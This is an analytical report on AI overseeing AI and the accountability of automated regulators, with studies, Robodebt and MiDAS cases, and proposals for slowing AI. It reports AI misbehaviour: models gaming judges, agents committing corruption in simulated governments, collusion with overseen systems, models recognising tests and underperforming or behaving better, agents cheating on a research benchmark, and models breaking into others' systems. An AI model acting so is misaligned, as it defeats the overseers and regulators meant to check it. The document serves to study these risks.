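*τ* × ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

If each AI overseer has a 10% chance of failing to check the next generation, failures are independent, and a new generation arrives every six months, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% in about three years and three months. By contrast, US regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.

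The percentages come from games far simpler than inspecting a frontier model, played by models that are now old, so they are not forecasts. Engels and colleagues also calculated the multi-step results from their fitted lines instead of running them, and assumed that the steps were independent. They told the models to deceive, and overseeing such models may differ from overseeing one that training has made deceptive. But a result this poor in simple games gives regulators no reason to assume that oversight will work across a wide capability gap in a harder setting.

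### Does the gap matter, or the judge?

A regulator can't control how capable the next frontier model will be, but it can try to improve its own overseer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the model's capability or the overseer's quality matters more. Wang trained two small language models on school mathematics and rewarded them whenever a judge model accepted their answers. The judge saw the problem and the solution but had no answer key.

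Training got more of the models' answers accepted by the judges without making the models better at mathematics. None of the 12 combinations of model and judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points. With one mid-sized judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Late in training, the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted 76–99%. The best judge accepted one answer that was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

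Better judges were fooled less deeply. The size of a judge's lead over the model explained less than the judge's own ability did. In one comparison that Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead started accepting wrong answers 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that improving an overseer is worthwhile even if the most capable models keep improving. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about a much weaker overseer.

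### Overseers that share a blind spot

One way to make up for an overseer's weakness is to use several overseers. If five overseers each miss 10% of violations, independently of one another, the chance that all five miss a given violation is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Suppose instead that 5% of violations fall in a blind spot that all five share, while each still misses 10% overall. Each then misses about 5.3% of the violations outside the blind spot, so the share that gets past all five is

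0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵ ≈ 0.05

About 1 violation in 20 gets through, 5,000 times as many as before. Adding another five overseers with the same blind spot would make almost no difference. Replacing one of the original five with a less accurate overseer, which misses 30% of all violations but does so independently of the others, would cut the share that gets through to 1.5%.

These mistakes are correlated errors, and training can make them worse. Bowkis and colleagues warn that when developers train AI to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The same could happen if a developer trained a model using the overseers' verdicts. If the share of violations in the blind spot rose from 5% to 20%, one in five violations would get through, even though the overseers were no worse than before.

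Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far real models share mistakes. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. In its simplest form it is

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

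where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Two independent overseers that each judge 90% of cases correctly would agree in 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree in 91%, *κ* is 0.5, and both are wrong in 5.5% of cases instead of 1%.

Goel and colleagues used a refined version that also considers which wrong answers a model favours and how confident it is. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba judged that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate.

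Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in a study of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when made by different companies. A regulator that buys its overseers from several suppliers may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

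Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, where shared mistakes are easy to count. Nobody has shown that overseers share mistakes to the same degree when they judge safety, and the 5% blind spot is only an illustration. But a regulator could measure the overlap before deployment by giving candidate overseers the same known violations and counting how often they miss the same ones.

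### AI agents in government roles

An overseer might also abuse its authority, even if it sees a problem clearly. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, March 2026) tested this risk by putting AI agents in charge of simulated governments. Each agent played an institution, such as a treasury, central bank or parliament, with its own goals and powers. Another AI acted as game master, passing on messages and deciding what happened without introducing any corruption of its own.

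The experiment had three regimes. The "communist" one concentrated power in a central executive and planning authority. The "socialist" one had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a planning commission. The "US federal" one had separate branches with formal checks and balances. All three were invented templates, so the results are not evidence about real countries.

A separate AI judge looked for 14 kinds of abuse in the transcripts. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one passage met set thresholds for severity and confidence. A narrower measure, core corruption, covered only eight kinds, such as bribery, embezzlement and favouritism. A third measure counted only severe cases of those eight.

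| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table gives the share of runs with a governance failure. Severe core corruption was rarer but still common. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it appeared in 10% of communist runs, 40% of federal runs and no socialist runs. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that government structure mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that failed almost every time.

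That conclusion rests on only 8 to 12 runs per figure. The 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97.5% for Claude's 80%, and 0.3% to 44.5% for its 10%. The regimes also differed in many ways, so it is unclear what made the socialist one safer. The federal regime had the most agents, and longer transcripts had more chances to fail because one bad passage was enough to fail a run.

Two of the paper's other claims are even weaker. It suggests that sufficiently capable models overwhelm any structure, but the largest Qwen model had less severe corruption than the second largest in two of the three regimes. It also says that simple safeguards sometimes help, but its appendix lists the relevant comparisons as not run.

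The AI judge seems reasonably reliable. People rated 200 of the passages, and the majority agreed with 82% of the judge's flags. The judge caught 74% of the passages that people considered corrupt, so it probably undercounted them.

The experiment gives regulators a good reason to test an overseer in the institution where it will work, alongside the other systems it will deal with, because a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a group. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those found by single agents.

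### Collusion between overseer and overseen

Having several overseers provides no protection if they cooperate with the system they are supposed to check. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines collusion among AI agents as cooperation that people do not want. It does not require a secret agreement. In one simulation the paper cites, pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude.

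Among people, collusion is easiest when a few participants deal with each other repeatedly, both sides gain, newcomers struggle to enter and outsiders monitor them poorly. AI oversight could easily meet most of these conditions. A handful of companies would supply both the overseers and the systems they watch, and the two would interact too often for any official to follow. By default, an overseer would gain nothing from leniency, but a regulator could accidentally create an incentive. For example, if it rewarded overseers whose decisions were rarely appealed, both overseers and developers would benefit from leniency.

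Regulators have long fought collusion among companies. They rotate staff so that inspectors don't grow too close to an industry, appoint independent monitors, and offer leniency to whoever confesses first. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price cartel it belonged to. Idowu and colleagues suggest equivalents for AI, such as rewarding the first agent to report a collusive scheme or adding agents whose only job is to look for one.

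Some of these remedies work less well on software. Rotation achieves nothing if the new overseer is a copy of the old one. A developer whose agent has been banned can change it slightly and release it under another name. Investigators may be unable to tell which part of an agent's training led it to collude. A ban on all contact between overseer and overseen would be simple to enforce, but the two need some contact to exchange evidence. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that a regulator can't count on agents staying separate just because somebody meant them to.

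### Regulators with older models

A regulator's AI overseer will usually be older than a laboratory's newest model. Companies use new models internally before they release them, and may give the most dangerous ones only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The regulator then needs time to buy the model, test it and get any approval the law requires. If time horizons double every four months, a six-month delay leaves the overseer with about a third of the newest model's time horizon, and a one-year delay with an eighth.

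An outdated overseer would raise false alarms as well as miss violations. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves and too little to more accurate ones. When a judge is wrong about a question, it marks a better model's correct answer as a mistake. A regulator that saw many such alarms might start ignoring them.

Developers also know more about their own models. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer may know a model's limitations and typical failures but keep them from the companies that use it, probably for commercial reasons. A regulator would need both a capable overseer and a legal right to that information.

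*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by providing better monitoring tools, or widen it by creating more work that needs oversight. Even good tools won't narrow the gap if companies leave them unused to save time or money.

A law could require developers to give the regulator each new model as soon as their own staff begin using it. That would remove the delay, but the regulator would then be checking a model with itself or a closely related model, which would probably share its blind spots. A rival company's newest model is probably the better choice because it would be about as capable and somewhat less similar, although the rival could benefit from a harsh verdict, which the regulator would have to guard against.

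### Tests that stop measuring

Regulators may not know how large the capability gap is. METR's measurements are unreliable for tasks above 16 hours, so a model with a 20-hour time horizon and one with a 200-hour horizon could look much the same. Longer tasks would help, but they are slow to create, partly because a skilled person has to be timed doing each one, which could take a month.

Safety tests have a different weakness. A model may recognise a test, sometimes from a trivial clue, and behave better than it would in normal use. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI research agent that puts the purpose of a test in a file name the tested model can read.

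Suppose 10% of models are unsafe, safe models always pass, and a test catches 90% of unsafe ones. A model that passes has only about a 1% chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models learn to recognise the test and only 10% of them fail it, that chance rises to about 9%. This is close to the 10% chance before testing, so the regulator learns almost nothing from a pass. The results would still look better, because more models would pass.

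Developers' own tests have already missed serious problems. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, which should help with that behaviour but may not detect problems it hasn't anticipated.

### Where checking is easier than doing

The regress is much less serious for work that is easy to check. Finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number can take a computer a very long time, but multiplying them to confirm the answer takes an instant. A simple overseer can check such an answer even if a superintelligence produced it. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where checking a solution is easier than producing one.

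A regulator could require developers to supply evidence that is easy to verify. For example, it could require a formal proof that a piece of software cannot leak data, instead of asking its AI overseer to find out whether it can. A small, well-understood program would check the proof line by line. The developer would have the harder job of producing the proof, but could use its newest model to help. Such a proof covers only the property that somebody specified, and nobody knows how to specify "this model is safe" formally.

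A stronger model can also learn from a weaker supervisor's imperfect answers and become more accurate than the supervisor. In experiments on small models by Goel and colleagues, the stronger models started at 75.1% accuracy on average, below the weaker supervisors' 79.2%, because the supervisors had already trained on the task. After learning from the supervisors' answers, the stronger models reached 82.5%. They gained most when their mistakes differed from their supervisors'.

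The strongest recent evidence in favour of AI oversight is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The researchers asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in other models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them and building on whatever scored best. A separate evaluator kept some test data hidden from them.

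The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a hidden benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and largely preserved the models' general ability. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

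The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not improve it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a regulator with a small budget could afford far more attempts with AI.

The main limitation for the question of oversight is that Opus 4.8 was correcting much smaller, less capable models, most with two to seven billion parameters, whereas a regulator needs to check models at least as capable as its own AI. In one early trial closer to the regulator's situation, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which then scored nearly as well on the ten faults as the version Anthropic released.

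The faults were also ones researchers already knew how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about judgements with no clear test of success, such as whether a large body of evidence shows that a new model is safe. People are unreliable at these judgements, so they can't train an AI to make them well or tell when it has made them badly. The August study is good evidence that AI can fix a fault once somebody has defined and measured it, but regulators also need to find faults that nobody has defined yet.

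Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and others trained models on data that imitated the benchmark. The true rate may be higher, because 2.4% includes only detected cheating and the monitor that approved the agents' code was itself Claude Opus 4.8.

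## Who answers for an AI regulator's decisions?

Even an AI overseer that never cheated and rarely made mistakes would suspend products, refuse licences and accuse people of breaking the law. Someone has to answer for those decisions to the people they affect. Governments usually try to keep a person responsible by having an official approve what the machine proposes.

### What a human signature adds

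An official's approval is a safeguard only if the official would notice a bad recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, makes this less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably.

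Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and found three kinds of requirement. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some insist that officials remain free to depart from its advice, and the strictest demand "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that the evidence supports none of them:

- An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything.
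- Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London believed that a facial-recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.
- Meaningful oversight is supposed to depend on understanding the algorithm, but explanations can make people trust its wrong answers more. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

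Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In one American county, child-welfare staff managed to override many of an algorithm's errors. But a little arithmetic shows why review gets harder as the machine improves. If an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and an official overturns a share *c* of its wrong decisions and a share *w* of its right ones, then

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

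Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and the official catches half of its mistakes but also overturns 1% of its correct decisions. The error rate after review is 1.98%, which is almost no improvement. If she overturns 3% of the correct decisions, she nearly doubles the error rate. To improve on this AI, she must be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, she only has to be more than four times as likely. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and a reviewer who catches the rare disastrous ones may be worth having even if she adds some minor ones.

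Automation bias may also be weaker in real offices than in experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. When experts did work that matched their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best recent evidence on experts who use AI, which comes from medicine. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. But in a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those who couldn't, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another trial, doctors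 trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from AI.

A regulator's work is closer to open-ended diagnosis than to screening scans for cancer. A radiologist screening scans looks for one thing in a familiar kind of image and often learns later whether the patient had cancer, but an official who approves the suspension of an AI model may never find out what would have happened without the suspension.

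### Losing the skill to supervise

Officials may also become worse at checking AI's work over time. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article published by the World Economic Forum, argues that people stay competent to supervise a task by doing it, and that they stop doing it once AI takes over. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. Better AI could therefore weaken oversight, because people hand more work to it and get less practice.

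The direct evidence for this loss is mixed. Sánchez reports a Polish study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so something other than AI use may have caused the fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after use of an AI tool. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used the tool and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors did better while using the tool but showed no lasting gain or loss of skill.

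In both studies, a tool highlights suspicious spots while a doctor still performs the whole procedure. An AI overseer would take over far more of the job, and officials hired after its arrival might never have judged a case alone. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. A regulator could give officials a random 5% of non-urgent cases and hide the AI's verdict until they had reached their own. Green mentions experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice after making a preliminary decision themselves. The regulator would also learn from these cases how often its staff and its AI disagreed.

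### Robodebt

Two governments have already used software to accuse large numbers of people, and official inquiries and courts have examined the results. In Australia, people on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. Under the automated Robodebt scheme, the welfare agency took each person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person didn't explain the difference, the agency used the average to calculate a debt.

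Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her $26,000 in earnings averaged $1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, so she appeared to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), it recorded that the government had wrongly claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The scheme has no ordinary error rate, because some of these people had been overpaid. But every debt based on income averaging alone was unlawful, because average income cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

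The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal rejected some of the averaged debts. The government did not challenge those rulings, which remained unpublished, but kept averaging other people's incomes. It relied on averaging alone until November 2019, when it conceded a test case more than four years after the first such debts. Refunds could not repair all the damage, and the commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

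Taxpayers bore most of the cost. The government paid $112 million in the 2021 settlement, in addition to the refunds, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another $475 million. The commission found that Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister when the scheme was approved and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. He denies this. In 2024 a public-service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had left. The national anti-corruption body opened an investigation into six people in February 2025.

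### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared benefit claims with employers' records and flagged any mismatch. According to allegations that a federal appeals court summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), it then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but the system inferred that intention from a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire. Michigan demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

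The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had played some part, for a total of about 44,000 wrong findings. Findings with human involvement were wrong much less often, although people may have handled different kinds of cases, and a 44% error rate still makes human review a poor safeguard.

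Michigan stopped using software alone to make fraud findings after almost two years, and finished its review in 2017. The state's supreme court did not rule until July 2022 that the victims could sue the state for damages. A $20 million settlement followed that year, nine years after the software's launch. The state moved the agency's director to another post, and the public paid most of the bill, as in Australia.

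### What these failures show about advanced AI

Neither system used anything like a frontier model. Anyone could reproduce Robodebt's calculation in a spreadsheet, so we can't use the error rates to estimate how often an advanced AI would be wrong. A capable AI would probably have recognised that many people earn unevenly, and it might have pointed out that the scheme was unlawful, as the government's own lawyers already had. Better AI doesn't help when the people in charge ignore unwelcome advice, and an obedient system would carry out their policy faster.

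Both systems also allowed appeals. In Australia, appeals corrected individual debts, but the rule that produced those debts stayed in force. An AI regulator needs a way for a successful appeal to suspend the rule until somebody has checked it.

In both countries, outsiders could understand the mistakes once they looked. A claimant with payslips could show that the average was wrong. If an AI regulator based an accusation on thousands of pieces of evidence and reasoning few people could follow, a wrongly accused company might not know what to disprove. Even if such mistakes were much rarer, each could take longer to correct than those in Australia or Michigan.

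Human approval can make it less clear who is responsible. Green reports that after a mistaken facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies that supplied the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. An official who approved an AI overseer's decisions could likewise be blamed for the mistakes of a machine she had neither chosen nor been able to check.

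Green would place responsibility on the leaders who adopt the algorithm. Before using one for an important decision, an agency would have to publish its reasons and evidence that the algorithm works and that people can oversee it in practice. The public would then review the plan, and the agency could not proceed without approval. This would have made it harder to bury the 2014 legal warning, provided the agency reported it honestly. But for an AI overseer, the evidence would describe only one version of the system. If the developer replaced the model every few months, the agency would have to repeat the review or rely on outdated tests.

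### Can an agency hand its decisions to a machine?

American lawyers disagree about how far the law should let agencies do this. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that existing US law can accommodate machine learning, even when it makes decisions with little human involvement. Congress may delegate power if it supplies an intelligible principle, the requirement that Caputo applied to AI governance. Coglianese and Lehr think an algorithm can meet this requirement unusually well, because its designers have to state mathematically what it should maximise or minimise. Agencies must also give reasons for their decisions, and could do this by disclosing the algorithm's objective, data and test results, even if nobody could trace how it reached each answer.

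One argument about due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away, relies on a balancing test from a 1976 Supreme Court case. Courts weigh what a person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The test may favour using an algorithm if it is more accurate than officials.

But an AI that is more accurate per case can still do more harm in total. Suppose officials judge 10,000 cases a year and get 5% wrong, while an AI judges a million and gets 2% wrong. The AI makes 20,000 mistakes a year to the officials' 500, and its mistakes may all come from the same fault. The appeals system would need to grow 40-fold to handle them.

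Legislatures gave power to unelected agencies because agencies have expertise, can exercise discretion and can adapt to new circumstances. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that an agency gives up the qualities that justified its power if it hands its decisions to software that its own staff cannot explain. They do not oppose all automation and would welcome tools that make agencies more expert.

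Both positions can be right, because a practice can be lawful and still weaken the reasons for having an agency. MiDAS fits Calo and Citron's criticism well, because it replaced judgement with a crude rule. An advanced AI might be more expert and more flexible than the staff it replaced, which would answer part of their objection. However, the expertise would then belong to a system that a private company had probably built and could change, whereas Congress gave the power to the agency.

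### AI that makes and enforces law

In *Superintelligence and Law*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to take on several legal roles at once, acting in ways that can break the law, using contracts and courts to pursue their goals, and helping to write, interpret and enforce the rules. AI has already begun drafting laws on a small scale. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a ChatGPT-written ordinance about water meters.

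These roles can conflict. An AI that helped write or enforce financial rules could make them more lenient for transactions carried out by AI agents, including itself. Kolt gives a milder example that already exists. Anthropic invited several Claude models to contribute to the document that governs Claude's behaviour, openly lists them as contributors, and uses the document to ask Claude to interpret it. Kolt also warns of a "legal monoculture" in which agents that draft laws and agents that judge cases run on the same few models, so an appeal from one to the other might repeat the original mistake.

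Kolt's point about enforcement applies even if the AI makes no mistakes. Legislators have always written laws expecting officials to catch only some offenders. If police detect one speeding offence in 100 and the fine is $200, each offence costs drivers $2 on average. An AI that detected every offence would raise that to $200, even though no legislature had voted for the increase. Perfect enforcement could also suppress civil disobedience, and it might punish people who think a law is unjust before they can challenge it in court. A legislature could deal with part of this by reviewing penalties whenever detection improves.

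Law written at machine speed could also stop working as law. People cannot obey rules that change before they can read them, or meet standards of care that only a superhuman system could satisfy. A rule that adapts continuously to each person would no longer be general or public, and Kolt thinks it would amount to arbitrary power. He accepts that law has long dealt with entities more powerful than any individual, such as corporations, though with mixed success. But corporations learned to shape the laws that govern them, and he fears AI agents could do the same.

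### Gradual disempowerment

The danger Kolt calls legal disempowerment is part of a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power or breaking its instructions.

One argument is that governments serve people partly because of elections and partly because states need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices, and citizens can refuse. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, every state might become like these oil states. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. Competition would drive each step, because governments and companies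 that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. Unlike Bostrom's scenario, in which competition eliminates minds that matter, this one still has people, but they no longer decide much.

An AI regulator could contribute to this while obeying every one of its guardrails. Suppose that 100 officials can each examine 20 cases a day, and that a new overseer makes 2,000 decisions a day, so officials can check them all. Ten years later it makes 200,000 a day and the staff is the same size, so they can check 1%. Its guardrails might then look like this:

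| Guardrail | What an auditor would find | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The overseer still covers only the systems named in the law | Those systems now run most of the economy |
| Forbidden actions | No violations | Companies avoid anything the overseer might object to |
| Thresholds | All within the legal range | Another AI proposes each change and officials accept it |
| Records | Complete and unaltered | Officials read summaries written by AI |
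| Human approval | A named official signs every suspension | She hasn't refused one for years |
| Appeals | The panel meets every deadline | Its members rely on AI to understand the evidence |
| Expiry | The legislature renews the law on time | Nobody has prepared an alternative |
| Safe stop | Two officials can still switch the overseer off | No one on duty has ever done its job |

Nobody in this example has broken a rule or deceived anyone, and the overseer may be making better decisions than people would. Kulveit and colleagues say such drift can happen even while each AI system follows its instructions. They therefore regard laws that require human oversight as useful but mostly a stopgap. The more such a law costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that imposes it alone may fall behind other countries.

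The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this picture is too passive, because Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance that each step is likely to provoke. People respond to what they believe a technology will do to them, just as customers who fear a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself, and that people are likely to mobilise for and against AI before or during its deployment. The local campaigns that stopped American data centres in 2026 are a small example.

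The oil-state comparison has limits too, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote. Strong institutions can evidently keep serving people whose labour the state doesn't need. But those pensioners live among people who do work, and people still staff Norway's police and courts. No country has shown that democratic control survives when the state needs almost nobody's labour.

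Jedlička's objection is a convincing reason to think that a smooth, unopposed loss of influence is unlikely, at least while AI's effects are visible and unpopular. The objection is weaker for a regulator that works well, because people rarely organise against a service that gives them little trouble. Robodebt's victims fought back because they received letters demanding money they did not owe, but people would receive no such letter about the loss of influence described in the table.

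### Can delegation be reversed?

A legislature could quickly repeal the overseer's authority, but people would then have to make its 200,000 daily decisions. At 20 cases a day each, that would take 10,000 trained officials, and the country has 100. If training took two years, the legislature would have to keep the overseer for at least that long or shut down the systems it watches. By then, hospitals, banks and power companies might depend on those systems so heavily that no government would dare to use its legal power to withdraw the delegation.

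A company that supplied the only workable AI regulator could raise its price or resist new limits, knowing that the government could not credibly threaten to switch suppliers. The government's loss of control might therefore benefit a small group of people long before it benefited any AI.

If no later government could realistically change course, the loss would count as irreversible harm, which regulation has to prevent even by the modest standard of keeping pace. But it would be hard to say when the loss happened. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure human influence directly, for example by tracking how complex legislation is and how much AI is involved in making policy. A regulator could also track how often officials overrule the AI and turn out to be right, and how many essential services would stop within a day of switching it off.

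Rehearsals would provide better evidence. The regulator could switch the overseer off in one sector for a day each quarter, as often as the stock exchanges test their circuit breaker, and have people take over. If they could not cope, the legislature would know that it had delegated more than it could take back, and it could limit the number of AI systems in that sector until people could manage. Each rehearsal would slow business and might let some violations through, so officials would face constant pressure to shorten or cancel it, especially after the overseer had worked well for years.

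## Could AI be slowed to the pace of regulation instead?

Regulators would depend less on AI overseers if AI developed slowly enough for people to follow it. At a quarter of the present pace, a safety threshold that now stays sound for three months would stay sound for about a year. If officials took six months to revise the threshold each time it became outdated, it would be sound two-thirds of the time instead of a third. They could achieve the same at AI's present pace by revising it in six weeks, but that would leave them little time to consult anyone or check their facts.

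Proposals for slowing AI differ in how far they go. Pacing slows progress, and a pause stops it for a limited time. A prohibition applies to one kind of system, usually superintelligence, and lasts until governments lift it.

### What inspectors would have to check

| Lever | What it limits | What inspectors must verify | A likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power a company or country has | Sales records and counts of installed chips | Smuggling or undeclared stocks |
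| Data centres | Where large-scale training can happen | Each site's location and what its chips are doing | Hidden sites |
| Limits on training runs | The computing power behind one model | Training records from audited sites | More efficient algorithms |
| Licences | Who may train or release a model | That the model matches the one the regulator approved | Unlicensed use inside the company |
| Triggers agreed in advance | Development after a warning sign | Test results for unreleased models | Training a model to underperform on the test |

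The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, works out the checks in most detail. The project is a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and it offers the US government four options:

- In a temporary pause, companies would spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. This is simple to check, although companies could stockpile training data for later.
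- Companies could instead spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
- Companies could use AI in their own research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to recognise when a model was helping with AI research.
- Each company could face a cap on the existential risk it creates, such as 1% a month, as estimated by independent assessors.

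Safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, and a company knows more about its own research than an auditor does. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used computing power meant for safety work to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

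The options that are easiest to verify are also the crudest. An auditor can measure how a company divides its computing power, but that split is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A risk cap addresses the danger directly, but it depends on assessors' judgement, which companies will try to influence and a hostile government could abuse. The 1% figure is also far from safe. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 30%.

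The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with employee-level access, backed by whistleblowers, would be enough to verify a slowdown within one country. An agreement between rival states would need more, because a government can tamper with its own data centres. The project suggests hardware such as network taps, which monitor the data moving between chips, and early measures against "dark compute" (chips outside the agreement). It also suggests AI auditors, whose memories inspectors could wipe afterwards to protect trade secrets. Slowing AI might therefore still require some oversight by AI, but the AI auditors would have a narrower job than judging whether a frontier model is safe.

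### The proposals of 2026

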